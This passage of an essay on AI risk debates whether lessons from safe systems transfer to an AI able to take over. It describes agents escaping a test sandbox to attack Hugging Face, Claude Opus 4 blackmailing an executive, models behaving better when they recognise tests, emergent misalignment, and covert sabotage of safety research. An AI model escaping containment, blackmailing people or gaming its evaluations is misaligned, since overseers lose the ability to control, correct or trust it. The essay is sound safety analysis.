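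This case therefore supports the optimists' view that developers could test dangerous combinations and often don't. OpenAI could have combined impossible tasks, long runs and a shared service in a more secure environment and watched for this behaviour. It had early signs that such a test was worth running.

But the incident also shows that testing a dangerous combination can itself be dangerous. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment. The agents still got out by linking weaknesses that nobody had known about, so the first thorough test of what they would do together took place partly on another company's computers.

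The incident wasn't a critical try, because people survived it and could study it. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI later withdrew the main model from use and published what it had learned. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Developers can now include this combination in their tests.

### Where these methods break down for AI

Combinatorial testing starts with a list of factors. Testers of a microwave oven can get most of the factors from its buttons, but nobody has a complete list of what might affect an AI agent's behaviour. Before the message board appeared, a tester listing the ways agents could talk to each other might not have thought to include a service for installing software.

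*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, gives two reasons why such a list is hard to write. Researchers lack a rigorous account of what a model's capabilities are, and agents that are safe individually may not be safe in a group. Developers can still add to their list after each incident, and they may turn on a factor nobody has thought of by varying the test conditions widely, but they can't know how much of the list is missing.

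The factors also affect one another. In the Hugging Face incident, impossible tasks led agents to search their surroundings. Some found the message board, which gave them new goals and new reasons to keep going. The main model had also gone through part of its training while agents were using an earlier message board, and OpenAI thinks this experience made it more likely to set one up again. What a model learned from using a message board is harder for testers to remove than the board itself.

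An AI agent can also look for dangerous combinations on purpose, whereas most of NIST's evidence comes from failures that nobody was trying to cause. If a fault needs six particular settings to be on, and each is independently on half the time, the fault will appear in only one run out of 64. An agent trying to cause the fault can set all six itself. Limits based on accidental failures may therefore be too low for agents that plan. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that people may miss if they assess each weakness separately.

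All these problems make testing harder, and better research could reduce them. A real opportunity to take power is different because, if premise 3 is correct, developers can't safely include one in a test at all.

Suppose a real opportunity to take over is one of the twenty factors in the earlier example. The factors form 190 pairs with four settings each, so there are 760 settings to cover. Only 38 of them include the real opportunity. Developers could test the other 722 and truthfully report that they had covered 95% of the settings, without trying a single case in which the AI could take over.

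If "access to passwords" in the invoice table stood for a real chance to take power, the company could test only the left-hand column, where it would measure failure rates of 0% and 1%. Those rates would be the same whether the failure rate with both factors present was 2%, 40% or 100%.

Developers can use a fake opportunity to fill in the right-hand column. If the AI treated the fake opportunity like a real one, the optimists would be right about this factor too.

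## Whether lessons from safe systems carry over

Whether an AI would treat a fake opportunity like a real one is part of a wider question about transfer, or how well findings made under safe conditions hold under critical ones. If enough of them hold, premise 4 is false. Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers is about transfer, although it has often looked like an argument about whether experiments are useful at all.

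### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejects the second claim and expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error, as they do in most other fields.

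Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, made a similar complaint in a comment on Christiano's essay. He thought talk of a "first critical try" plays down how much people can learn from non-critical tries. Like Ng, he thought developers might catch AI systems deceiving people before the systems were good at it.

The charge doesn't fit item 3 of Yudkowsky's list, where he grants that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. In his 2026 essay on irretrievability, he also denies ever having said that people should ignore earlier AIs and work everything out from theory. His defenders then said the question had always been whether people will learn *enough* before the critical try, and that critics kept answering the easier question of whether they will learn anything.

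That reply seems right, but it helps Yudkowsky less than it might appear to. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a nurse who has taken a six-week Portuguese course can interpret for a patient who is deciding about surgery. The hospital has to find out how much the nurse learned and how difficult the conversation will be. It can't settle the question just by pointing out that language courses teach people Portuguese or that surgery is irreversible.

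Several readers of the 2026 essay thought the remaining disagreement was about how much the lessons from safe systems would carry over to AI, and that historical analogies couldn't settle this. One noted that the essay shows how a problem can be very hard despite many reassuring features, which is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's view that the AI problem *is* that hard.

Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect that few lessons will carry over. He thinks the change from a weak AI to one that could kill everyone will be much larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. He also points out that we can't learn whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a clever thief would return the ten. These are good reasons to think AI is a harder case than Mars Observer, but they don't establish how much harder. The thief example also assumes that the borrower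 wants to steal, and whether an AI would want anything similar is part of what people are trying to find out.

### A plan built on trial and error

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how developers might rely on iteration. They train a model to be helpful and honest, then examine it with several kinds of test. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model once the signs have stopped, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

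The plan rests on the hypothesis that this process will probably reach a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic isn't certain of either part. It admits that under this plan it largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and it expects alignment in the near future to look more like today's machine-learning engineering than like aerospace engineering.

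No single test has to be very good. If each of six tests catches a misaligned model 60% of the time, and the tests miss for unrelated reasons, the chance that such a model gets past all six is $0.4^6$, or about 0.4%.

Repeating the process makes the calculation less comfortable. Let $a$ be the chance that a round of training produces an aligned model and $c$ the chance that the tests catch a misaligned one. Suppose that the tests never reject an aligned model and that the developer keeps going until a model passes. The chance that the model it releases is misaligned is

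$$\frac{(1-a)(1-c)}{a + (1-a)(1-c)}.$$

The table shows the result for tests that catch 99% of misaligned models.

| Chance that a round of training succeeds | Average number of rounds | Chance that the released model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The tests are equally good in all three rows, but they give much less assurance in the last one because the developer tests so many bad models that one is likely to pass.

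Anthropic says the severity of this problem depends partly on how likely one thinks misalignment was to begin with. The tests may also get worse with each round, because the process favours whatever kind of model they miss. Anthropic thinks a developer might safely go through thousands of rounds with a large and varied set of tests, but that a handful could be too many with only two or three tests. But each failure should also teach the developer something that makes the next round more likely to succeed. The number of rounds is informative too, and under the plan, developers should change course if they keep failing in the same way.

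*Putting up Bumpers* covers only systems that are roughly as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects both parts of its hypothesis to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. By then it hopes to have trustworthy AI researchers that can do much of the safety work. So the plan needs lessons from today's models to carry over only to systems at roughly human-expert level. For more capable systems, including any able to take over, it relies on the AI researchers' work.

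Some of Yudkowsky's critics use the same idea to answer his worry about problems that first appear late. If a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in weak systems. If it appears late, the earlier systems don't have it and can safely do a lot of useful research. The difficult case is in between, when a problem first appears in the AI systems doing the research. Anthropic lists this as a danger because a misaligned AI doing safety research could sabotage that work without anyone noticing.

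### Forecasts from smaller models

Transfer between safe systems is much easier to measure, because researchers can make a prediction and check it. Their best results concern a model's average error in predicting text. That error, $L$, falls roughly as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model became, and researchers estimate the other constants from models they have already trained.

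Many researchers had found this method unreliable for very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute this mostly to poorly chosen training settings, such as how far each step of training changes the weights. They fitted the curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they couldn't estimate a usable curve. With 64 combinations the curve was visible but predicted the larger model poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

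This supports optimism about prediction, because an apparent limit was largely due to a lack of effort. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors compound as researchers extend the curve, and their largest model is tiny compared with commercial ones.

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), re-examined results from 46 tests that another group had given to models of various sizes. On 18 of the tests (39%), scores improved along a simple curve as the models' average error fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend. Changing the scoring rule, as Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, removes some but not all of these irregularities.

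A trend that holds in one study can also disappear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two groups both used, and three of them showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups used some of the same training text but differed in details such as how many answers the models could choose from. If such small differences can change the trend, it is hard to be confident in a forecast for conditions that differ in many ways.

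The 39% figure describes one collection of tests and isn't the chance that a forecast about a dangerous AI will be right. Lourie and colleagues say that the figure reflects current practice, which better methods might improve.

The 2026 paper relies on the finding that models with the same average error on the same training text tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand. A developer may therefore predict the next model's average error accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do, which helps explain how both results can be true.

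### Forecasts of rare failures

Developers also want to predict what a finished model will do when far more people use it than could test it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this from tests in which nothing goes wrong.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so even a request that it nearly always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure that chance for each test request and look at how it grows for the riskiest requests as the number of requests increases. In many of their experiments, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divided $-\ln p$ by roughly the same factor, where $p$ is the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest request.

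The numbers in this example are invented, and $-\ln p$ halves at each step.

| Number of requests | $-\ln p$ for the riskiest request | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer that tested 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answers. But by measuring the probabilities in the first two rows, it could predict that 100,000 requests will include one that gets a harmful answer about once in seven attempts.

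To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They took samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and fitted a straight line to the ten highest risk scores in each sample. They used the line to forecast the probability for the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

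Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasting method on behaviour closer to the concerns behind premise 4. They gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing that answer was off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

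This is some of the best evidence that people can predict failures they haven't seen. But Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so their experiments show only what happens when there are more requests. They say they didn't study new kinds of requests.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real messages that people had sent to a chatbot and a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case they illustrate, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

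This can happen when real use includes a rare kind of request that the sample lacks. Suppose that one request in a hundred million gets a model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million requests will probably contain none of these, while ten billion real requests will contain about a hundred. If the rare requests work differently from the common ones, we can learn little about them from the common ones, and no way of drawing the line will help. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, however small the typical difference between test requests and real ones, the gap between their worst cases can be as large as we like, given enough requests.

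The proposed remedy is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, further training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But this training requires examples of the rare requests, or at least of the kind of situation in which they occur. Under premise 3, developers have no such examples from critical conditions.

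Other researchers deliberately make failures more common so that they can count them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of a model, collecting its harmful answers and correcting for how much more likely the change made those answers. This method can estimate a very small probability from a modest number of samples, but only for a request the developer already has, so it doesn't help with requests nobody has thought of.

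### A result that researchers didn't expect

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a finished model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should rule over people. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

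Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

A surprising result can look obvious afterwards, so before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is direct evidence that people who worked on such models couldn't foresee the effects of a small change in training.

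The effect has held up, though it varies a lot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication on GPT-4o in which the rate of deception rose by 23 percentage points, and notes that another group found no effect in Qwen3-32B, an open model. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers have since produced broad misalignment with other kinds of narrow training data, including bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks. The same paper mentions the objection that commercial developers don't train models only on one narrow kind of bad data, so these experiments may be a poor guide to normal training.

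Researchers have also begun to explain it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to a "misaligned persona". Those patterns predicted whether a model would be broadly misaligned, and changing them changed its behaviour.

Marks and Christiano could reasonably count this episode in their favour. Researchers discovered the problem in a model that posed no danger, reproduced it, and had some idea of its cause within about a year. Yudkowsky could answer that they took a year to get there and did so only after the problem had appeared. On a critical try, developers would need to foresee the problem or have already met something like it.

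The attempts to fix it are more troubling for premise 4. An obvious remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on such mixtures, appeared aligned in the standard tests whatever the share of insecure code. But when it received standing instructions about programming before the same kind of question, it again gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly.

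A developer that ran only the standard tests would have concluded that the remedy worked, simply because those tests left out the context that brought the behaviour back. In the formula from the section on practical unpredictability, these tests measured $p$, but the problem was in $r$.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a good test result misleading even if the test includes the right situation. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution fully only during the test. American regulators said in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but an AI could come to behave similarly without anyone intending it, if it learned during training that certain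 situations were tests and that good behaviour in them earned a high score.

Anthropic has published evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), its researchers gave models control of email at a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

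That gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. A model already heading towards blackmail might have treated the situation as real for that reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report that came with that model, describes a more direct check. Researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognising tests, and it behaved somewhat worse in some tests. The system card also reports that Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations that an automated auditor produced. That figure counts only suspicions the model expressed, so the true rate of recognition could be higher.

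A clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. With 3,000 representative trials and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, so the bound rises to 1%. If it recognises every fake opportunity to take power, those trials provide no evidence of what it would do with a real one.

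In the bumpers example, the chance of missing a misaligned model was 0.4% only because the six tests missed for unrelated reasons. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may pass all the tests of behaviour together, so its chance of getting through could be close to the 40% chance of passing one. This is a good reason for Anthropic to include methods that look inside the model as well as tests of its behaviour. Anthropic argues that a model trying to get past all of them would have to hide its intentions from those methods and also tell real opportunities from the many artificial ones. It thinks no model of roughly human ability could do that, but doesn't guarantee it.

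Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from real users' requests. That should help them detect everyday misbehaviour, but under premise 3 they would still have to fabricate any opportunity to disempower humanity.

### What the evidence means for premise 4

None of these results requires strong emergence, since all the models were ordinary computations. "Emergent" in the title of Betley's paper means only that narrow training had a broad effect.

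Weak emergence isn't needed either. Researchers had to run the models to discover emergent misalignment, but they could do that safely, and they can now use the persona patterns as a partial shortcut for predicting it. The results are mainly relevant to the practical reading, and they support different conclusions depending on what changed between the observation and the forecast.

| Source | What changed | Effect on the practical reading of premise 4 |
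|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | Size of the model | Weakens it, because careful work made average error predictable |
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Size of the model and details of the test | Supports it for many abilities, at least with current methods |
| Jones and colleagues | Number of requests | Weakens it where the requests stay of the same kind |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Kind of request | Supports it where rare requests are missing from the tests |
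| Betley and colleagues | Training data | Supports it, though researchers found the problem safely |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Context of the question | Supports it, because standard tests missed the problem |
| Anthropic on evaluation awareness | Whether the model thinks someone is testing it | Supports it most directly, since a critical try isn't a test |

On a critical try, nearly all of these would change at once. The system would be more capable, it would meet new situations, and it might know that its opportunity was real. Developers could get some idea of each change's effect by measuring it separately, but the changes could also interact.

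Developers could measure transfer more directly by predicting, before they train each new model, how it will behave in situations its predecessor never faced, and then publishing how accurate those predictions were. If they got every important prediction right for five generations in a row, the formula for clean records would put the 95% upper bound on their failure rate at 45%, which would only just meet the low standard Yudkowsky sets in the preamble to *AGI Ruin*. Ten generations would lower the bound to 26%. Both figures assume that the step to a system able to take over resembles the earlier steps, which Yudkowsky doubts mainly because people survived all the earlier ones.

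## From "we cannot predict it" to "it will probably go wrong"

Even if the lessons from safe systems don't carry over and nobody can predict how an AI will behave once it is able to disempower humanity, it doesn't follow that the AI will behave badly. Premise 5, that failure is then likely enough to matter, is a separate claim. Critics think unpredictability undermines it, because if nobody can predict what the system will do, nobody can predict that the outcome will be catastrophic either.

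Yudkowsky and Soares seem to invite this objection. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay for the AI company Mechanize, quotes the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Both parts of this claim can be true. Nobody can predict the winning number in a lottery, but a person with one ticket can be confident of losing because they know how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares need to know something similar about AI to be confident that its preferences won't match ours.

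Some optimists draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and recommended going ahead. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might do, such as studying us or buying uranium, and killing everyone would be only one of them. That wouldn't make its probability 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely, and this objection applies to arguments for reassurance as much as to arguments for alarm.

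### When an unexpected strategy is harmless

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine how an AI failure could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They point out that an unexpected strategy can still have an acceptable outcome. An AI may do exactly what its designers wanted by a method they never thought of, or it may get a high score by exploiting something they forgot to forbid.

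They also prove a simple result about when surprises are harmless. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the value of a course of action $\pi$ by human standards, and $G_S(\pi)$ the score the AI is trying to maximise. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available course of action, then the one with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse by human standards than the best one.

Suppose a delivery firm's AI chooses the route with the highest score, and every score is within 3 points of the route's true value. If the best route is worth 90, its score is at least 87. The route the AI chooses must score at least as much, so it is worth at least 84. The manager may have no idea which route the AI will choose, but he knows it will be at most 6 points worse than the best one.

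The result requires the score to be accurate for *every* available option. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error which looks small in tests may be much larger for the options a powerful system finds. The firm's score might be accurate for every route on public roads but far too high for a route through a private garden. So the firm doesn't need to know which route the AI will take, but it does need to know that the score is accurate for every route the AI might find. For a critical try, this is again the question of transfer.

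Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each later step too. For an AI's harmful behaviour to cause extinction, the harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and humanity has to be unable to survive or recover. Premises 1 and 2 already cover some of this, since they concern an AI that could disempower humanity beyond repair. So premise 5 is mainly about whether the AI would try to do that.

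### Whether any evidence could count against the case

Barnett and colleagues argue that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, which would make it "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training didn't include, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. A person could have many motives for sharing food, but nobody would take the murderous one seriously without specific evidence.

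The comparison works for cookies because colleagues have had countless chances to poison one another and have hardly ever done so. No AI has had a comparable chance to take over the world. S.K., who reposted Mechanize's essay with replies inserted, makes this point and adds that a current model would gain nothing by destroying humanity because it couldn't survive on its own.

Both sides would therefore expect good behaviour today, so it is weak evidence for either. But this also means the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both. If premise 3 is true, nobody can safely test beforehand whether an AI would keep behaving well once it could take over.

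The charge counts more heavily against the book's confidence. Its online supplement lists six episodes that supposedly fit a theory of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4's blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human failings. S.K. answers with another case, GPT-4o's unexplained obsession with spirals. If the theory would fit human failings and strange ones equally well, neither kind is much evidence for it.

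The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious than most of these episodes, but it doesn't settle the dispute either. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a scorer worked, and Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that AI systems would cheat to get high scores. The attack makes it harder to dismiss dangerous behaviour by AI agents, but it isn't direct evidence that they would disempower humanity if they could.

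A claim that is hard to test can still be true, but anyone who is very confident in it needs some other support for it.

### Predicting the outcome without the steps

Proponents often reply that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as when they expect a strong chess program to win but cannot predict its moves. But such predictions depend on knowing what the system is trying to do, and the developers of a trained network may not know. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that whatever a superintelligence wants, it will probably get more of it by surviving and gaining resources. People could then predict that it would seek both without knowing its goal.

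This is a further claim about AI, and it needs evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that survival and resources are useful for some goals in some environments. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that ideal decision-makers tend to keep their options open in certain mathematical settings, but it doesn't show that a trained network will do so. Gathering resources can take a lot of effort or provoke opposition, and an AI's goal might favour accepting an authorised shutdown.

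Unpredictability might also hinder the AI. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that markets and societies are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict accurately, which would make a successful takeover less certain. This is a fair objection to the claim that the AI is guaranteed to win. But people can often predict complex systems in broad outline, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same, which might be enough for a takeover.

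### How few goals are safe

Another reply is that training could produce any of a vast number of goals, very few of which would be safe for humans. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, calls caring about people in the right way "a narrow target". In *disjunctions antipredictions etc*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecast an "antiprediction". He thinks that saying aliens won't have a sense of humour only means that their minds will fall outside the small region of possible minds that have one, even though it sounds like a specific claim about aliens.

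A critical essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, reconstructs the book's main argument as follows. A more powerful AI will have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that say "you are so helpful". It could pursue any of a huge number of things nobody anticipated, and people would not survive most of them.

But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. In *counting arguments and ai*, segyges objects that the same reasoning would prove that a phone's autocorrect can't work, because it could suggest an enormous number of wrong words. Yet autocorrect does much better than chance.

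We can put this in a formula. Let $f$ be the fraction of possible goals that are safe, and suppose that training is $w$ times as likely to produce any given safe goal as any given unsafe one. The chance of a safe goal is then

$$\frac{fw}{fw + (1-f)}.$$

The table assumes that only one possible goal in a million is safe.

| How many times training favours a safe goal ($w$) | Chance that the AI's goal is safe |
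|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% |

We therefore learn very little from counting goals until we know how strongly training favours the safe ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could easily have predicted. The essay that argues people will plausibly be fine discusses a related example, contraception, which people use although evolution favoured those who had descendants. It replies that most people still want children, and that models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. Barnett and colleagues add that evolution could shape the brain only through genes, while training adjusts every weight in a network directly. Emergent misalignment is evidence for the other side, because a small amount of training on insecure code had much broader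 effects than researchers expected.

This evidence is about what training does, and it would matter just as much if AI behaviour were easy to predict. A commenter on the same critical essay illustrates the difference with the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone who hasn't worked it out might give each digit a one-in-ten chance, but one of the numbers is 10, so the last digit must be 0. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found similar, though less tidy, reasoning about AI. If so, his case for premise 5 rests on a prediction that catastrophe is likely rather than on unpredictability.

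Even an AI with mostly unsafe goals might spare people. According to one reply in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, an advanced civilisation could keep humanity from causing serious trouble using much less than a trillionth of its resources, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for the AI to spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI would have to care about people in precisely the right way, and that a partial version of human values doesn't guarantee this. The argument that an AI might spare people is also more relevant to extinction than to disempowerment, since an AI could take control and leave everyone alive.

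### How often first attempts fail

Proponents also argue that first attempts at hard engineering often fail. Yudkowsky's space probe examples can't show how often, because they are hand-picked. To estimate the failure rate, somebody would have to choose a set of first attempts without looking at the results.

The answer would depend heavily on what went into the set. Alexander gives two rough counts. The rate is about 0% if AI belongs with the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and about 100% if it belongs with the dozen or so occasions when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor. He doesn't rely on either figure, because someone would first have to explain why one comparison is better than the other.

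Most first attempts that fail produce something that doesn't work. A rocket may explode on the launch pad, and an AI may crash or produce nonsense. To disempower humanity, an AI has to work extremely well while pursuing the wrong aim. The general failure rate for new machines would therefore overstate the danger, unless developers find nearly all the ordinary faults but fail to notice wrong aims. That might happen, because a broken system is much easier to notice than one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to act on the wrong aim.

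Barnett and colleagues doubt that the critical system will be much like a first attempt. They expect AIs to spend a long time at a middle level of power, like that of Microsoft, which governments can't simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. Developers could keep correcting problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Developers would then have more practice than NASA had, but they would still have to apply the lessons to a system that no longer had to accept corrections.

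### One range, several probabilities

Two people can agree about what the tests show and still disagree about whether to expect disaster. Suppose Amina and Tom, who sit on a licensing panel, agree that the tests show only that an AI's chance of failing on the critical try is between 0.1% and 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, each considers only the two ends of the range.

Amina thinks training usually produces safe goals and puts 95% of her confidence in the low figure. Tom thinks it rarely does and puts 90% of his in the high one. Their overall estimates are:

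$$\text{Amina: } 0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 60\% \approx 3.1\%$$

$$\text{Tom: } 0.10 \times 0.1\% + 0.90 \times 60\% \approx 54\%$$

Tom and Amina agree on how unpredictable the system is, but Tom thinks catastrophe is more likely than not and Amina thinks it very unlikely. If the panel accepts risks of up to 5%, Amina will vote to approve the system and Tom won't. If the limit is 1%, neither will. Amina's estimate would fall below 1% only if she put more than 98% of her confidence in the low figure.

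They can't resolve the disagreement by averaging over the range, because two neutral-sounding ways of weighting the rates give different answers. Treating every rate as equally likely gives an average of about 30%, while giving equal weight to each doubling, so that the step from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as the step from 30% to 60%, gives about 9%. Alexander's rule that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50% has a similar problem, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He doesn't use the rule for AI, and bases his 33% estimate of extinction on having thought about the question.

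Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts figures like these with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to estimate that 36 in every 100 children died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his estimate. Nobody can check Amina's 95% that way, so the panel shouldn't treat 3.1% as a measurement. The panel still has to decide, though, and approving the system under the 5% limit means accepting her view of the risk over Tom's.

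### Who has to prove what

Many people would tell the panel to refuse until the developer shows that the system is safe. This is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. A regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without predicting that it will kill patients.

The case for the rule depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of joining or rejecting the international treaty against superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. A country that halts development may lose medical, economic and military benefits and fall behind countries that carry on, while a country that continues may contribute to human extinction. Barrett and colleagues note that a country could reverse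 either choice, by leaving the treaty or by joining it later. But joining later helps only if nothing irreversible has happened before then, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the builder.

What a builder can prove depends on the kind of system. Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations by whether a system exists and whether people can observe and test it.

| System | Main evidence | How people can check the conclusion |
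|---|---|---|
| Exists, and people can test it directly | Measurements and experience of the system itself | Against the system |
| Exists, but people can't test it exhaustively | Tests, similar systems and past operation | Partly against the system |
| Doesn't exist yet, but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components and mature theory | By comparing the argument with precedent and theory |
| Is unlike anything before it | Analogies, rough historical rates and disputed theory | By expert review of the reasoning |

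Regulators often have to make safety-critical decisions about systems that nobody has built yet. A nuclear regulator, for example, can't check a finished reactor when assessing a new design, but it can use experience with older reactors, tests of the new reactor's parts and well-established physics to judge whether the builder's safety argument is reasonable.

Barrett and colleagues put the book's superintelligence in the last and hardest row because it has no predecessors and no mature theory. Experience can't confirm either the book's conclusion or the argument for it. They break the book's case into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it will be misaligned, it will overpower people, and the first lethal failure will be final. They suspect it would be hard to rebut every serious objection to this case. A developer trying to prove that superintelligence is safe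 would have equally little experience and theory to rely on.

It's debatable whether the first AI able to take over belongs in that row. It might be the next version of an existing model, and Barrett and colleagues count next-generation systems as a known kind. But regulators rely on mature theory as well as predecessors, and developers of large networks don't yet have such a theory. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much the lessons from predecessors would transfer to such an AI.

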